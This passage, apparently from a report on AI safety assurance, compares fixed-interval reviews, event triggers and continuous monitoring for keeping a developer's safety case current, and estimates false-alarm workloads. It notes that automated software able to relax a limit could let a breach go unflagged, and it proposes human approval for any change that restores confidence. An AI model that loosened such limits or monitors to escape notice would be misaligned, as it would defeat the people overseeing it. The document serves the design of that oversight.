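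*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes work in which software goes beyond flagging claims and modifies the argument itself after it detects a hazard. This is risky if the software can also relax a limit, because it could change "ten in 10,000" to "20 in 10,000" and the breach would no longer be flagged. For a dangerous model, it would be safer to let software lower confidence in a claim automatically but require people to approve any change that restores it. Cârlan and colleagues accept that the initial argument still has to be correct.

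### Intervals, triggers and monitoring compared

| Method | What it finds best | What it tends to miss | When it finds a problem | Main burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | Outdated assumptions and gaps between teams | Anything that appears just after a review | After three months on average, with six-monthly reviews | Months of expert work, even if little has changed |
| Event trigger | The effects of a known change or incident | Changes nobody records or recognises as important | Before release, if the developer classifies the change correctly | Tests and paperwork that increase with every release |
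| Continuous monitoring | Measurable changes in behaviour or use | Rare events and anything without an indicator | Within hours or days | Data storage, loss of privacy and false alarms |

False alarms could take up a lot of staff time. If Alder checked 50 indicators daily and 1% of the checks gave a false alarm, its staff would have to investigate about 180 false alarms a year. They could loosen the limits to get fewer false alarms, but they would then learn of some real problems later. Monitoring may also require the developer to keep conversations that users would prefer it to delete.

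If a developer doubles its number of releases, the work from event triggers roughly doubles, while the work of a full review depends more on how many separate services and safeguards the developer has. Frequent releases therefore strengthen the case for automated tests that take little work at each change, but not for a full review each time.

Even with excellent monitoring, periodic reviews would be necessary to check whether the indicators and triggers are the right ones. Reviewers could start by listing every safety problem found since the last review and counting those that users, journalists or outside researchers reported first. If outsiders reported most of them first, the developer would need different indicators, and checking the existing ones more often would not help much.
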